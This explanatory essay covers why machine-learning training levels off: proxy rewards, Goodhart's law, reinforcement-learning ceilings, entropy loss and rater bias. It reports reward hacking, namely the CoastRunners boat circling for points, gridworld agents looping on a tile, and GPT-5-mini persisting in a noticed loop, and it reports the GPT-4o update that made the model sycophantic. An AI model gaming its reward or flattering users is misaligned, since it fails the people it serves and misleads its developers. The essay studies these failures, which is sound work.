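# Why a Model Stops Improving, and Why More Data or Training May Not Help

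## How training works, and the argument to be tested

Training a machine learning model means repeatedly adjusting it to improve a number computed from its outputs. Developers choose a number they expect to track something they want, such as correct answers or useful advice. More data and computing power usually improve both the number and what developers want. But a model can stop getting better at what they want even as data and computing power keep growing. This can happen because the training method has reached an ordinary limit, or because the number no longer tracks what developers want and further training brings the model closer to the wrong thing.

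A boat-racing agent is the standard small example of a score that fails to match what the designers wanted. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a video game in which people try to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the others. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, but OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than it could have by completing the course in the normal way.

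Because training used only the score, more games would have given this agent more evidence about how to collect points, but none that the race mattered. It might have learned to circle more tightly or improved its timing.

That answer is reasoning, but researchers have since come close to testing it with a miniature version of the race. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a set of grid-based games in which the agent receives a visible reward while a hidden score measures what the designers want. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned these games into text and trained language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward alone. In the boat race, the models learned to step on and off a single arrow tile. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the visible reward settled at about 22 and the hidden score ended near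 0, compared with about 50 for steady laps. (The 14-billion run stopped before it had fully converged.) Before training, the same models scored near the floor on both measures, with no such gap, so the training produced the gap.

The gridworld is a milder case than the lagoon in CoastRunners, where circling earned more than racing. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) give the gridworld's rules in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*. An arrow tile earns 3 points and every move loses 1, so stepping onto the tile and back nets one point, and fifty moves of this earn about 25. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model that Çağatan and Zhao tested without training it on the game, did complete laps, and it earned a visible reward of 24 in fifty moves. The visible reward therefore hardly distinguishes racing from looping. Çağatan and Zhao attribute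 the looping to poor exploration, since the trained models never tried a lap and so never received the reward for one. By this arithmetic, though, a lap would not have earned them noticeably more.

### How a model is adjusted

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Training repeats a short cycle. The training program runs the model on some examples, computes the number, works out for each parameter which direction of change would improve that number, and moves every parameter slightly that way. If the number is a loss L, meaning something to push down, one step is

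θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, the gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss changes as each one changes, and η sets the size of the step. Nothing else enters the update, so what the developers want affects the parameters only through their choice of loss, examples, starting point and model design. The *training target* is the quantity that the updates actually push up or down. The *intended goal* is what the developers want the model to do, whether or not any formula captures it.

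In supervised training, every example comes with the output the model is meant to produce. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that output, so the loss is near zero when p is close to 1 and large when p is close to 0. Developers first train language models this way to predict the next word or piece of a word in a vast body of text, then often continue with example answers written by people or other models. The training pushes the model to match the supplied outputs, including any that are wrong.

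Reinforcement learning needs no supplied output. The model, which in this setting goes by the name *policy*, produces outputs of its own, each output receives a score called a reward, and the updates make high-scoring outputs more likely. For many tasks nobody can write down a formula for the score. Paul Christiano and colleagues addressed this in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) by asking people to compare short stretches of an agent's behaviour and inferring the reward from their choices. In the version for language models, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answer they prefer. It assigns each answer a score r, and its own training lowers

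log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

which shrinks as the score of the chosen answer pulls ahead. The policy then trains against the reward model's scores, which are available for far more answers than people could ever compare.

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a *checker*, an automatic test such as an answer comparison or a unit test. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced this method under the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A correct answer earns a fixed reward, and any other answer earns 0. The training loop described in *ReSyn* (2026) samples several candidate answers to a question, scores each one 1 or 0, and adjusts the model to make passing answers more likely and failing ones less likely. Checkers also make mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) notes that the method applies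 only where someone can verify the output objectively, and that even there the reward usually captures a narrow notion of quality.

### Three curves

"Performance" in a training run can mean at least three things, though people tend to speak of it as one. The training target is the loss or reward that the updates directly optimize. An evaluation score comes from a test that the developers run alongside training, such as a benchmark or a trial with users. The updates do not directly optimize this score, but like the training target, it is a stand-in for the intended goal. Performance at the intended goal is what the users or designers actually get, and often nobody measures it.

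In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) argue that engineers using RLHF commonly take a rising reward as a sign that the model is improving, although the reward model, the policy training and the evaluations are numerically separate and nobody has shown that they are correlated. Lambert and Calandra call the resulting error objective mismatch. A similar mismatch affects ordinary language-model training, where the loss measures the prediction of one word-piece at a time but nearly all evaluations judge the whole answer.

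OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update's training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which it treats as a proxy for usefulness, generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Once released, the model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began a full rollback four days after the rollout started. Some expert testers had reported before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. Nathan Lambert, who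 teaches a course on these methods, remarks in *Lecture 9* that the training run looked healthy on the company's own metrics.

In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Jack Clark (2025) says there is no difference between the boat and a language model trained on a reward that correlates with being helpful. He seems right about the mechanism, but a company can revise a reward for helpfulness when it sees what the reward produces, whereas the game fixed the boat's score in advance.

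*Proxy reward* is the score that an imperfect stand-in for the intended goal gives in training, such as the points in CoastRunners or a reward model's output. *True reward*, also called gold or oracle reward, is the score that the same outputs get from a trusted standard. The hidden performance function of the gridworlds is an exact true reward because the designers wrote it down. Leike and colleagues observe that in real applications this function exists only implicitly, in the behaviour that the designers want. Any true reward that researchers measure in those applications is therefore also an approximation, though a better one than the proxy. A *misdirected system* is a model whose training target or learned rule differs from the intended goal. A *plateau* is a stretch of training in which true reward stays level, below what is attainable, whatever the proxy reward does. A *collapse* is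 a fall in true reward during training.

Researchers also want to know how far training has carried the policy from where it began. *KL divergence* measures this by comparing the output probabilities of the trained policy π with those of the starting model π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) over outputs y sampled from π

The KL divergence is zero when the trained policy and the starting model give every output the same probability. If the starting model gave an answer one time in ten and the trained policy always gives it, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3. Charts of RLHF runs often put KL divergence on the horizontal axis instead of training steps. Many training set-ups also subtract a multiple of it from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point.

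A model with one parameter can show the curves separating. Suppose the developers want θ = 3 but wrote the loss as (θ − 5)². Training starts at θ = 0 with a step size of 0.25, so each step halves the distance to 5.

| Step | θ | Training loss (θ − 5)² | Error against the intended goal (θ − 3)² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 9 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 1.56 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 4.38 | 0.39 | 1.89 |
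| Limit | 5 | 0 | 4 |

The training loss falls at every step. The error that matters drops almost to zero, then rises and settles at 4. That is much higher than the error after the first step, but still lower than the error with no training. Extra steps bring θ closer to 5 but don't change that value.

### Overfitting and overoptimisation

The last rows of that table can look like overfitting, because in both cases a training curve improves while something else gets worse. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes the two by what the second curve measures. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples, so it does well on those but badly on new examples of the same task, judged by the same standard. *Overoptimisation* means pushing the proxy reward so far that true reward levels off or falls. An overoptimised model gets better at earning the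 proxy reward on both old and new examples, but the proxy is a flawed measure of true reward. Lambert's examples include confident, wordy answers that score well without being more helpful, and the repetition of rare word-pieces that happen to raise a reward model's score.

The usual test for overfitting, which scores the model on examples held back from training, can therefore miss overoptimisation. If the developers score those examples by the same proxy, an overoptimised model passes. A boat that had memorised one course would fail on a second, but one that had learned to look for clusters of reappearing targets might still score highly there.

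The usual statement of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart gave the original version in a 1975 article on UK monetary policy, writing that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control.

### The argument

Goodhart's law is an adage and gives no mechanism. The argument that more data and computing power cannot fix a misdirected system is more specific and has three premises.

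1. Training moves a model towards the best score on its training target.
2. More data and compute bring it closer to that best score.
3. The outputs that score best are not the ones that the developers intended.

So more data and compute will not deliver the intended goal.

Let J(π) be the value of the training target for a policy π, and let V(π) measure how well π serves the intended goal. Under the first two premises, the trained policy approaches π*, the policy with the highest J. The third premise is that V(π*) is lower than the highest attainable V. If V changes smoothly with the policy, the trained policy's V approaches V(π*) and so ends up below the highest attainable V.

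This conclusion does not imply that V falls at any point in training, or that V(π*) is bad. In the one-parameter example, the fully trained model beats the untrained one. Premise 2 holds only if "more data" means more of the same kind, from the same source and scored in the same way. Training uses an estimate of J from a finite sample. More data brings the estimate closer to J, and more compute lets training raise the model's score on that estimate further, but neither changes J. Premise 3 holds only if every top-scoring policy is an unintended one. Where racing and looping earn nearly the same, as in the gridworld, the training target allows the intended behaviour but does not favour it, so the outcome depends on where the model started and what it happened to try.

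One of the four main objections is to premise 3, because errors in the scoring may average out. If a checker wrongly rejects some answers and wrongly accepts others without any pattern, a large enough sample might still push the model in the right direction. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive a correction that uses the checker's error rates to make the updates right on average.

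Another objection challenges the condition in premise 2, because new data may change the target. New human comparisons produce a different reward model, and a new kind of feedback adds a new component to the reward. OpenAI suggested in 2016 that a very small amount of human evaluation might have kept the boat from going in circles. The 2025 thumbs-up signal also changed a target, but made it worse.

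One could also accept all three premises and doubt that they matter much, because an imperfect proxy may be good enough. Even the post about the boat acknowledges that easily measured proxies often work well. Lambert notes that RLHF became popular by making chatbots somewhat better to use, and that a proxy guided all of that improvement.

Finally, capable models may infer what their developers intended. Çağatan and Zhao gave the text version of the boat race to four larger models without describing the goal or training them on the game. GPT-5-mini fell into a two-cell loop and continued even after its reasoning noted the oscillation. Qwen3-235B-Thinking followed the circuit and finished with a hidden reward of 48, close to the maximum. A model that can infer the task from the grid's layout might keep to that task even where the score allows other behavior.

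## Why training levels off even when the target is right

A model can stop improving even when its training target is right. It may already perform as well as any model could, it may be too small, or the useful data may have run out. Its updates may also have become too small to matter, or it may have stopped producing different answers. More compute does not help with several of these limits, so a plateau that persists with more compute is weak evidence that the target is wrong.

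### Error floors, model size and data

Even a perfect model would have some error. If a fair coin flip determines which of two words comes next, the best prediction gives each word a probability of 1/2. The loss, −log p, is then log 2, or about 0.69, however long training lasts. Ordinary text also has this property, because several continuations of a sentence are usually reasonable and the writer chose only one.

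Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text:

L(N, D) = E + a / N^α + b / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third shrinks as the data grows, but E stays the same. The fitted values were E = 1.69, a = 406.4, α = 0.34, b = 410.7 and β = 0.28. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they give 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Unlimited text would lower this only to about 1.77 for the same model, and halving the data term takes roughly twelve times as much text. The curve never becomes completely flat, though it can easily look flat. Nobody has observed E directly. It is estimated by extending the fit to infinite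 model size and data, and its value would be different for another kind of text.

The formula assumes that every token is new. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that training on the same text for up to four passes was almost as good as training on fresh text, but that further repetition eventually stopped helping.

The effect of model size is easier to study when the correct answer is certain. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) trained language models on computer-generated proofs. Each model had to name the next step without writing out any reasoning. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps a model must search ahead to tell the right step from a dead end. Progress slowed along a curve that levels off, and the maximum lookahead estimated from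 that curve rose with model size, from 51 for 410 million parameters to 82 for 1.4 billion and 235 for 2.8 billion.

Some plateaus in these experiments came from the order of the training examples rather than the model's size. Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, stalled at about 45 percent accuracy when it trained from the start on lookaheads of up to 256. With the same compute, it reached 98 percent when the problems began easy and grew harder by eight steps at a time. When the difficulty rose by 64 at a time, it got no further than a lookahead of 128. All three runs used the same model and correct training answers.

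The measure itself can also saturate. In *Neural Computers* (2026), Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues trained a video model to render a computer terminal, and its image-quality scores levelled off at about 25,000 training steps. They attribute this more to the quality and pacing of the training data than to model capacity, and they describe it as early saturation of the scores, not a complete halt in learning. Whole-screen scores like these mostly reflect the background, so small text can blur without lowering them much.

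### The ceiling of a reinforcement-learning recipe

For reinforcement learning, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed a different formula. They trained models on mathematics problems with automatic checkers and fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the results:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. It is the share of answers that the checker accepts, with sixteen answers to each of 1,000 problems kept out of training.
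- R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the *ceiling*, the level that the recipe approaches as compute grows without limit. A recipe here means one combination of model, data, algorithm and settings.
- C_mid is the compute at which half of the total gain has arrived.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

If R₀ = 0.30, A = 0.61, B = 1 and C_mid = 2,000 GPU-hours, the fraction of the gain reached at 2,000 hours is 1/2 and the pass rate is 0.455. At 8,000 hours, C_mid/C is 1/4, the fraction is 1/1.25 = 0.8, and the pass rate is 0.30 + 0.31 × 0.8 = 0.548. The pass rate reaches 0.592 at 32,000 hours and 0.605 at 128,000, so the last 96,000 hours add little more than one percentage point even though the target is right. The real fit for the final recipe had the same ceiling but a B of 1.92 and a C_mid of 2,542, so about 90 percent of the gain came by 8,000 hours, compared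 with 80 percent in this example.

The project used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. Khatri and colleagues first tested design choices one at a time in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and ran the stable ones for longer. They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reverted each choice in turn in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. A sigmoid fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the rest, with a ceiling of 0.645. A power law like those used for pre-training, fitted to the same part of the run, predicted that the model would eventually solve everything.

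Two of the choices that changed the ceiling affect how updates are calculated. One was the loss type, the rule that limits how strongly an update responds when a token's probability has changed since the model wrote the answer. Training reached a higher ceiling with two newer rules, CISPO and GSPO, than with the common DAPO rule. With DAPO, changing the threshold at which the limit applies also changed the ceiling.

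The other was numerical precision. One program generates the answers and another computes the updates, and small differences in their arithmetic give the same token slightly different probabilities. Each update depends on the ratio of these probabilities, so the mismatch distorts the update. Computing the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, with the same problems, checker and reward. A developer who saw only the run heading for 0.52 might have blamed the model or the reward, and training longer the same way would not have revealed the mistake.

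Longer answers, larger batches and a larger model also raised the ceiling, and all three delayed the midpoint:

| Version of ScaleRL | Ceiling A | C_mid in GPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Answers of up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Larger model, Llama-4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 |

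Smaller batches looked better early in training and lost later, so a short comparison would have picked the worse recipe.

Other choices mainly changed the speed, such as how the algorithm averages the loss over answers, how it rescales rewards, and whether it generates new answers while it updates the model. The line between the two groups is rough. Khatri and colleagues list the ordering and selection of problems among the choices that affect speed, yet in their own comparison, dropping problems that the model already solved nine times in ten raised the fitted ceiling. In the 16,000-hour runs, undoing any single choice left the ceiling within 0.02, which is also the variation between identical runs. That includes the precision fix, so its gain of 0.09 belongs to the weaker recipe that Khatri and colleagues started from. (On the larger Scout model, the fix still helped when everything else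 was in place.)

A is a ceiling on the checker's score. In these experiments the checker removes the reasoning and compares only the final answer with a reference, so an unsound solution that ended in the right number would count towards A. The sigmoid extrapolates this proxy reward, and it would fit just as well if the true reward had levelled off much earlier. Even two valid sets of tests can show different trends. Smaller-batch runs stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their pass rate on held-back problems from the training collection continued to rise.

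### Runs that end before the bend

Few developers can afford to train until the curve bends. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (July 2026), Shen, Li and colleagues object that nobody can identify a ceiling reliably without runs long enough to reach saturation. Cheng, Huang and colleagues make the same point in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026). Over a short range, the sigmoid is close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. A line gives only a height and a slope, which are not enough to determine the three unknowns A, B and C_mid, so different ceilings can fit the same early results.

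The worked example shows how badly this can go. The second recipe below also starts from 0.30, but has a much higher ceiling, a gentler slope and a later midpoint.

| GPU-hours | A = 0.61, B = 1, C_mid = 2,000 | A = 0.92, B = 2/3, C_mid = 10,392 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.403 | 0.408 |
| 2,000 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| 4,000 | 0.507 | 0.515 |
| 32,000 | 0.592 | 0.721 |
| 128,000 | 0.605 | 0.822 |

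Up to 4,000 hours the two stay within one percentage point of each other, which ordinary noise would hide.

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base for 200 steps, once on mathematics and once on mathematics with some programming. A sigmoid and a straight line both fitted the results almost perfectly. When they continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run curved towards a plateau.

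The curves that Khatri and colleagues fitted to the first 8,000 hours did predict the runs' results out to 16,000. But the midpoint was near 2,500 hours, so the runs were already well into leveling off by 8,000. The sigmoid therefore seems trustworthy for runs of that length and much less so for shorter ones. The exact values of 0.52 and 0.61 come from the shorter comparisons, so they deserve less confidence than the ceiling of the 100,000-hour run.

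Shen and colleagues avoided estimating ceilings in most of their work. They used chess, where it was feasible to vary both pre-training and reinforcement learning, with models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters. The models learned from human games, then from synthetic reasoning traces, then from puzzles that gave a reward of 1 only if every move was correct. At a given amount of reinforcement learning, models with lower pre-training loss solved more puzzles, and the rank correlation strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 in absolute value as that amount grew. Models that had seen more games also improved faster. So a disappointing reinforcement-learning run may be due to a weak starting model, and the remedy may be to improve the earlier training.

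A learning-rate schedule can also produce a plateau. Developers usually shrink the learning rate, the step size η in the update rule, as training proceeds. Each gradient is noisy because it comes from a small sample of examples, so large steps keep the parameters jittering around a good setting, while small ones let them settle. But smaller steps also flatten the training curve. If η halves every 1,000 steps and the gradients stay the same size, all the steps after the first 1,000, however many there are, move the parameters no farther in total than the first 1,000 did.

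In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted a mathematics model from an apparent plateau and trained it for 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate. The share of problems it answered correctly, regardless of formatting, rose from 0.300 to 0.408. Because the restart combined a constant rate with extra steps, this comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

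Other measurements by Du and colleagues suggest why the curve had seemed to level off. A shorter run had mostly taught the model to put its answer in the required format, which it did 9 percent of the time before training and 53 percent after. They also tracked features inside the model, and about 86 percent of the features' strengthening came in the first 50 steps. Formatting improved quickly and reasoning slowly, so a score that counts both would rise sharply and then appear to stop.

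### Losing variety

In reinforcement learning the model generates its own training examples, so it can run short of useful ones while plenty of problems remain. Common algorithms sample a group of answers to each problem and compare every reward with the group's average:

advantage of answer i = r_i − mean(r)

If all sixteen answers fail or all sixteen pass, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to that update. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, sixteen answers will include at least one success only 1.6 percent of the time. As training continues, the model samples rewarded answers more and more often, and the alternatives less.

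Researchers measure this loss of variety with entropy, H = −Σ p log p, summed over the possible next tokens. It is zero when the model always makes the same choice. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted the relation

R = d − c·exp(H)

where R is performance on test problems and c and d are fitted constants. On this account performance rises only as entropy falls, and it tops out at d − c when H reaches zero. A developer could then read the ceiling off the early part of a run.

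Khatri and colleagues disagree that entropy predicts performance so well. They compared ScaleRL runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048 and found that entropy fell along nearly identical paths, yet the larger batches gave much better results on outside tests. Raising entropy alone may therefore not raise the ceiling. An entropy relation could still hold within one recipe, since c and d could differ between recipes.

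Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, trace part of the problem to how training weights easy and hard problems. Let p be the model's chance of solving a problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average of p, whereas maximum likelihood, the standard objective in supervised training, raises the average of log p. All the methods they compare follow an average of w(p)∇p, the gradient of the success rate multiplied by a weight:

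| Method | Weight w(p) | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary expected reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, a widely used algorithm | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1/p | 100 | 2 | 1 |

GRPO gives a problem that the model almost always solves as much weight as one it almost never solves, whereas maximum likelihood gives the hardest problems the most weight. The maximum likelihood gradient can't be computed exactly when successes are rare, so MaxRL approximates it by averaging over only the successful answers in each group. With sixteen answers per group, a problem the model solves 1% of the time gets a weight of about 14, and this weight approaches 100 as the groups grow.

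One experiment tested the effect of repeating a fixed dataset by training a model of 360 million parameters on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, for up to 50 passes. Two standard methods, GRPO and RLOO, reached their best single-attempt accuracy at about ten passes. MaxRL improved more slowly at first, but its accuracy overtook theirs at about 30 passes and was still rising at the end. The standard methods also lost much of their *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, while MaxRL stayed above the untrained model on this measure for much of the run.

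Repetition was not the whole cause. In a second experiment with a million distinct mazes, GRPO and RLOO ended with almost no gap between pass@k and single-attempt accuracy, so further attempts rarely solved a maze that the first had not. All of these objectives reach their maximum when the model solves every problem. Where the standard methods stopped short of that, the weighting was at least partly responsible.

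### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

If reinforcement learning can only make a model's existing solutions more frequent, it should level off once those solutions have become reliable. The main evidence for this view comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared trained models with their base models, the versions before reinforcement learning. The trained model usually does better when each gets one attempt per problem, but the base model matches or beats it when both get many attempts.

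Training can raise a model's single-attempt accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose the base model solves one problem 10 percent of the time and another 1 percent of the time, and training changes these rates to 90 percent and zero. Average single-attempt accuracy rises from 5.5 to 45 percent. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

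Du and colleagues found a similar pattern in 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when they sampled it 64 times on each. They also recovered about 80 percent of the training gain by strengthening a few formatting-related features inside the base model. The study used small models and fairly easy problems, where hidden ability is most likely to exist.

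One reply is that a base model that guesses often enough will sometimes reach the right number through bad reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that grading the reasoning can change the comparison. Another reply comes from *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), which reported that prolonged training runs extended the range of problems a model could solve.

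Cheng and colleagues observed both outcomes with the same trained model. On most mathematics tests, accuracy with one attempt rose and pass@1024 fell. But on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, accuracy with one attempt rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and pass@1024 rose from 34 to 51 percent. When they sorted the solutions by strategy, they found that training had reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's sixteen attempts. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model lacked the strategy. They also prove that shifting probability among existing strategies can widen or narrow coverage at any given number of attempts.

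In the chess experiments, Shen and colleagues estimated the probability of every legal move before and after reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had started below 5 percent, and at other times reinforced a wrong move that the model already favoured. Uniform sharpening, which would raise every probability to the same power and then rescale, described these changes only moderately well.

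Whether a model loses coverage also depends on the training method. Tajwar and colleagues trained two larger models on about 50,000 mathematics problems. GRPO lowered pass@k at large k, as Yue and colleagues would expect, but MaxRL raised it above the base model's in seven of eight comparisons.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as new. A language model gives every possible string of tokens some probability, however tiny, so in the strict sense training never adds an answer that was impossible before. Whether training levels off depends on whether the model produces successes often enough to learn from them. Evidence up to 2026 suggests that sharpening is the main effect of many short runs on familiar mathematics, but that rare solutions can become common if training samples and rewards them. If a model never samples a success, longer training of the same kind has nothing to reinforce.

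### A stalled run and a stalled field

A ceiling applies to a particular training recipe, and developers change recipes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on this index. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives OpenAI's model of that name, released in September 2026, a score of 167. Another Epoch AI analysis, from September 2026, finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

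The index tracks whichever model leads at the time, so it can rise steadily while every individual run levels off. A run that levels off is therefore poor evidence that the field has stalled, and a rising index does not show that any particular recipe can still improve. The index also cannot show whether developers are training towards the right things, because it is built from benchmark scores, which stand in for the intended goal.

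## Which errors more data removes and which it keeps

The people and programs that label a model's outputs make mistakes, and collecting more labels corrects only some of them. A *random error* does not depend on any feature of the output except whether it is right, as when a rater sometimes clicks the wrong button. These errors cancel out with enough labels. A *systematic error* depends on a feature of the input or output other than whether the output is right, as when raters favour the longer of two answers even if the extra length is padding. Such errors recur however many labels are collected, so a model can learn them.

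### Bias and variance

Suppose developers want to know how often the longer of two answers is better. It is better 50 percent of the time, but their raters choose it 55 percent of the time. The developers average n labels, each of which is 1 if the rater chose the longer answer and 0 otherwise.

Call the true share μ and the raters' tendency b, which here is 0.05. This constant part of the error is the *bias*. Each label also has a random part ε, which averages zero over many labels:

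label = μ + b + ε

The average of n labels misses the true share by b + ε̄, where ε̄ is the average of the n random parts. Squaring this gives b² + 2bε̄ + ε̄². If the developers repeated the whole exercise many times, the middle term would average zero. The last term would average σ²/n if the labels are independent, where σ² is the variance of a single label, a measure of how widely labels scatter. So

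mean squared error = bias² + variance / n

A yes-or-no label with a nearly even split between the two answers has a standard deviation σ of about 0.5. The typical error in this table is the square root of the mean squared error.

| Labels | Bias² | Variance / n | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.071 |
| 10,000 | 0.0025 | 0.000025 | 0.050 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0025 | 0.00000025 | 0.050 |

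Going from 10,000 labels to a million makes no visible difference to the error, but it makes the wrong answer look more certain. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about 2σ/√n on either side of the estimate. Around an estimate of 0.55, it runs from 0.45 to 0.65 with 100 labels, which includes the true value of 0.50. With 10,000 labels it runs from 0.54 to 0.56, and with a million from 0.549 to 0.551. Both of these intervals miss the true value because the formula includes the variance but not the bias.

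Raters who work under the same conditions may make correlated errors. If the errors in every pair of labels have correlation c, the variance of the average is (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)c), which approaches cσ² as n grows. Even if c is only 0.01, the typical error never falls below 0.05, the same floor that the bias produced. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider this possibility for raters under sustained stress. They argue that the effects of a rater's state average out if those effects are independent and centred on a stable preference, but persist if conditions push most raters the same way for a long time. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but report no measurements.

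Biases that differ from rater to rater are easier to remove. Suppose these biases average zero across raters, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Ten thousand labels from ten raters then leave a typical error of about 0.017, while the same number from a thousand raters leaves about 0.005. Hiring more raters reduces the error, but collecting more labels from the same ten hardly does.

### The closest wrong answer

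A model with wrong assumptions can also settle on a wrong answer, even when every label is right. The economist Halbert White worked out what that answer is in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (Econometrica, 1982).

Let p be the probabilities that actually generate the data, and p_θ the probabilities that the model gives when its parameters are θ. Maximum likelihood chooses the θ with the highest average of log p_θ(y) over the data. As the data grow, this average approaches

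average of log p(y) − KL(p ‖ p_θ)

where both terms are averages over outputs y drawn from p. The KL divergence is the same measure as for trained policies, here taken from the source of the data to the model. Changing θ has no effect on the first term, so the highest likelihood goes with the smallest divergence. If some θ reproduces p exactly, the divergence reaches zero and the model finds the truth. Otherwise it converges to the θ with the smallest divergence, or, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi puts it in a review of White's book on the subject, to the best approximation to the truth.

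The closest fit in this sense can still be far from useful. Suppose raters correctly choose the longer answer 20 percent of the time for quick factual questions and 60 percent of the time for requests for advice. A very simple reward model can represent only one length preference for all questions. If the data contain equal numbers of both kinds, the best fit is the average, 40 percent, which is wrong for both. Another million comparisons in the same proportions will leave it at 40 percent. If nine in ten comparisons concern advice, the best fit becomes 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 60 = 56 percent, and the model switches from scoring short answers higher to scoring long ones higher, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed. KL divergence weights each kind of mistake by how often the data contain that case, so the closest fit depends on the mix of questions.

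A more flexible model, with separate preferences for the two kinds of question, would fix this. It would not fix a bias in the labels, because a model flexible enough to match the raters perfectly also matches their bias. Label bias can also be harder to detect. White derived tests that use the data to reveal a model's wrong assumptions, and noted that a misspecified model may still get particular quantities right. But a bias shared by the raters may leave no mismatch between the model and the data for such tests to find.

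### Large samples of the wrong people

Data can be misleading even if every recorded answer is accurate, because some people are likelier to answer than others. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the resulting error. If a sample contains n people out of a population of N, so that f = n/N, then

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

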